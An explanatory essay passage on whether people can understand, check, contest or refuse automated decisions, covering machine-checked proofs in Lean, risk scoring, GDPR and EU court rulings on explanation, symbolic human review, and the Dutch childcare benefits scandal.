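
People might want to understand a decision, check that it is correct, contest it before someone who can change it, or refuse to go along with it. They might be able to do one of these things without being able to do the others.

| Decision | Understand it | Check it | Contest it | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor prescribes a pill | Partly | By asking another doctor | Yes | Yes, by not taking it |
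| The state sends a tax bill | With an accountant's help | By redoing the sums | By appealing | No |
| Every lender uses the same secret credit score | No | Only the data that went into it | Only by correcting the data | Only by going without credit |
| A computer proves a theorem | Perhaps not | With a program that checks proofs | By showing that the theorem doesn't mean what people think | Nobody has to act on it |

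Mathematics has the clearest cases of checking without understanding. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 without knowing how somebody found those factors. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a computer language that lets a small program check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. A mathematician can therefore trust such a theorem before following its proof. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

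Somebody still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means. Lean's standard library, for instance, defines any number divided by zero as zero, so "1 ÷ 0 = 0" is a theorem there. This convention is harmless to people who know it but could mislead anyone else. Definitions are usually much shorter than proofs, so people can concentrate on reading the definitions.

Most public decisions have no such proof, because people disagree about the premises. Consider a council that has to close one of two hospitals. Closing the northern one would add 10 minutes to the journeys of 10,000 people, and closing the southern one would add an hour for 1,000 people. A computer could prove that closing the southern hospital adds less travel time in total (60,000 minutes against 100,000). It could also prove that closing the northern one adds less time for the people worst affected. Neither proof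 would show which of these matters more, or whether the council's population forecast was right.

People can check some predictions against what happens later. If a program gives each of 1,000 prisoners a 20 per cent chance of reoffending and about 200 of them reoffend after release, its figure was right on average. But this reveals little about any one prisoner. And if judges keep everyone the program rates as high-risk in prison, nobody will learn how many of them would have reoffended.

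### Rights to explanation and human review

European law has protected some of these abilities for decades. Danaher quotes a 1995 directive that gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced it in 2018, lets people ask for human intervention, contest such a decision and receive meaningful information about the logic behind it.

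In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what that information must include. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the check had used and how, in terms an ordinary person could follow. Handing over a formula would not be enough. A company can no longer automatically withhold an explanation by claiming that it would reveal trade secrets. A court or regulator must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

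The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

A company can get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the program recommends. Courts sometimes reject this. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of several drivers was little more than symbolic. Reviewers may also be unable to do what the law requires. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them.

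The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that human review may not be a real check on a program. The tax authority used a program to give applications a risk score, and officials examined the riskiest ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials got no information about why a score was high. Over the years, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many of them could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament eventually exposed the injustice. They didn't have to understand the program to show that families had not cheated. The government resigned in January 2021.

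American law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but the official guidance says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The bank might therefore tell the woman with 97 small marks against her about only four of them. If she fixed all four, her score would rise from −37 to −33, and the bank would refuse her again.

These rights also apply mainly to decisions about one person, such as whether to approve a loan or dismiss an employee. If a collective recommended closing a hospital or lowering a limit on carbon dioxide, data protection law would not entitle the people affected to an explanation. They would need elected representatives willing to reject the recommendation until someone could explain it.
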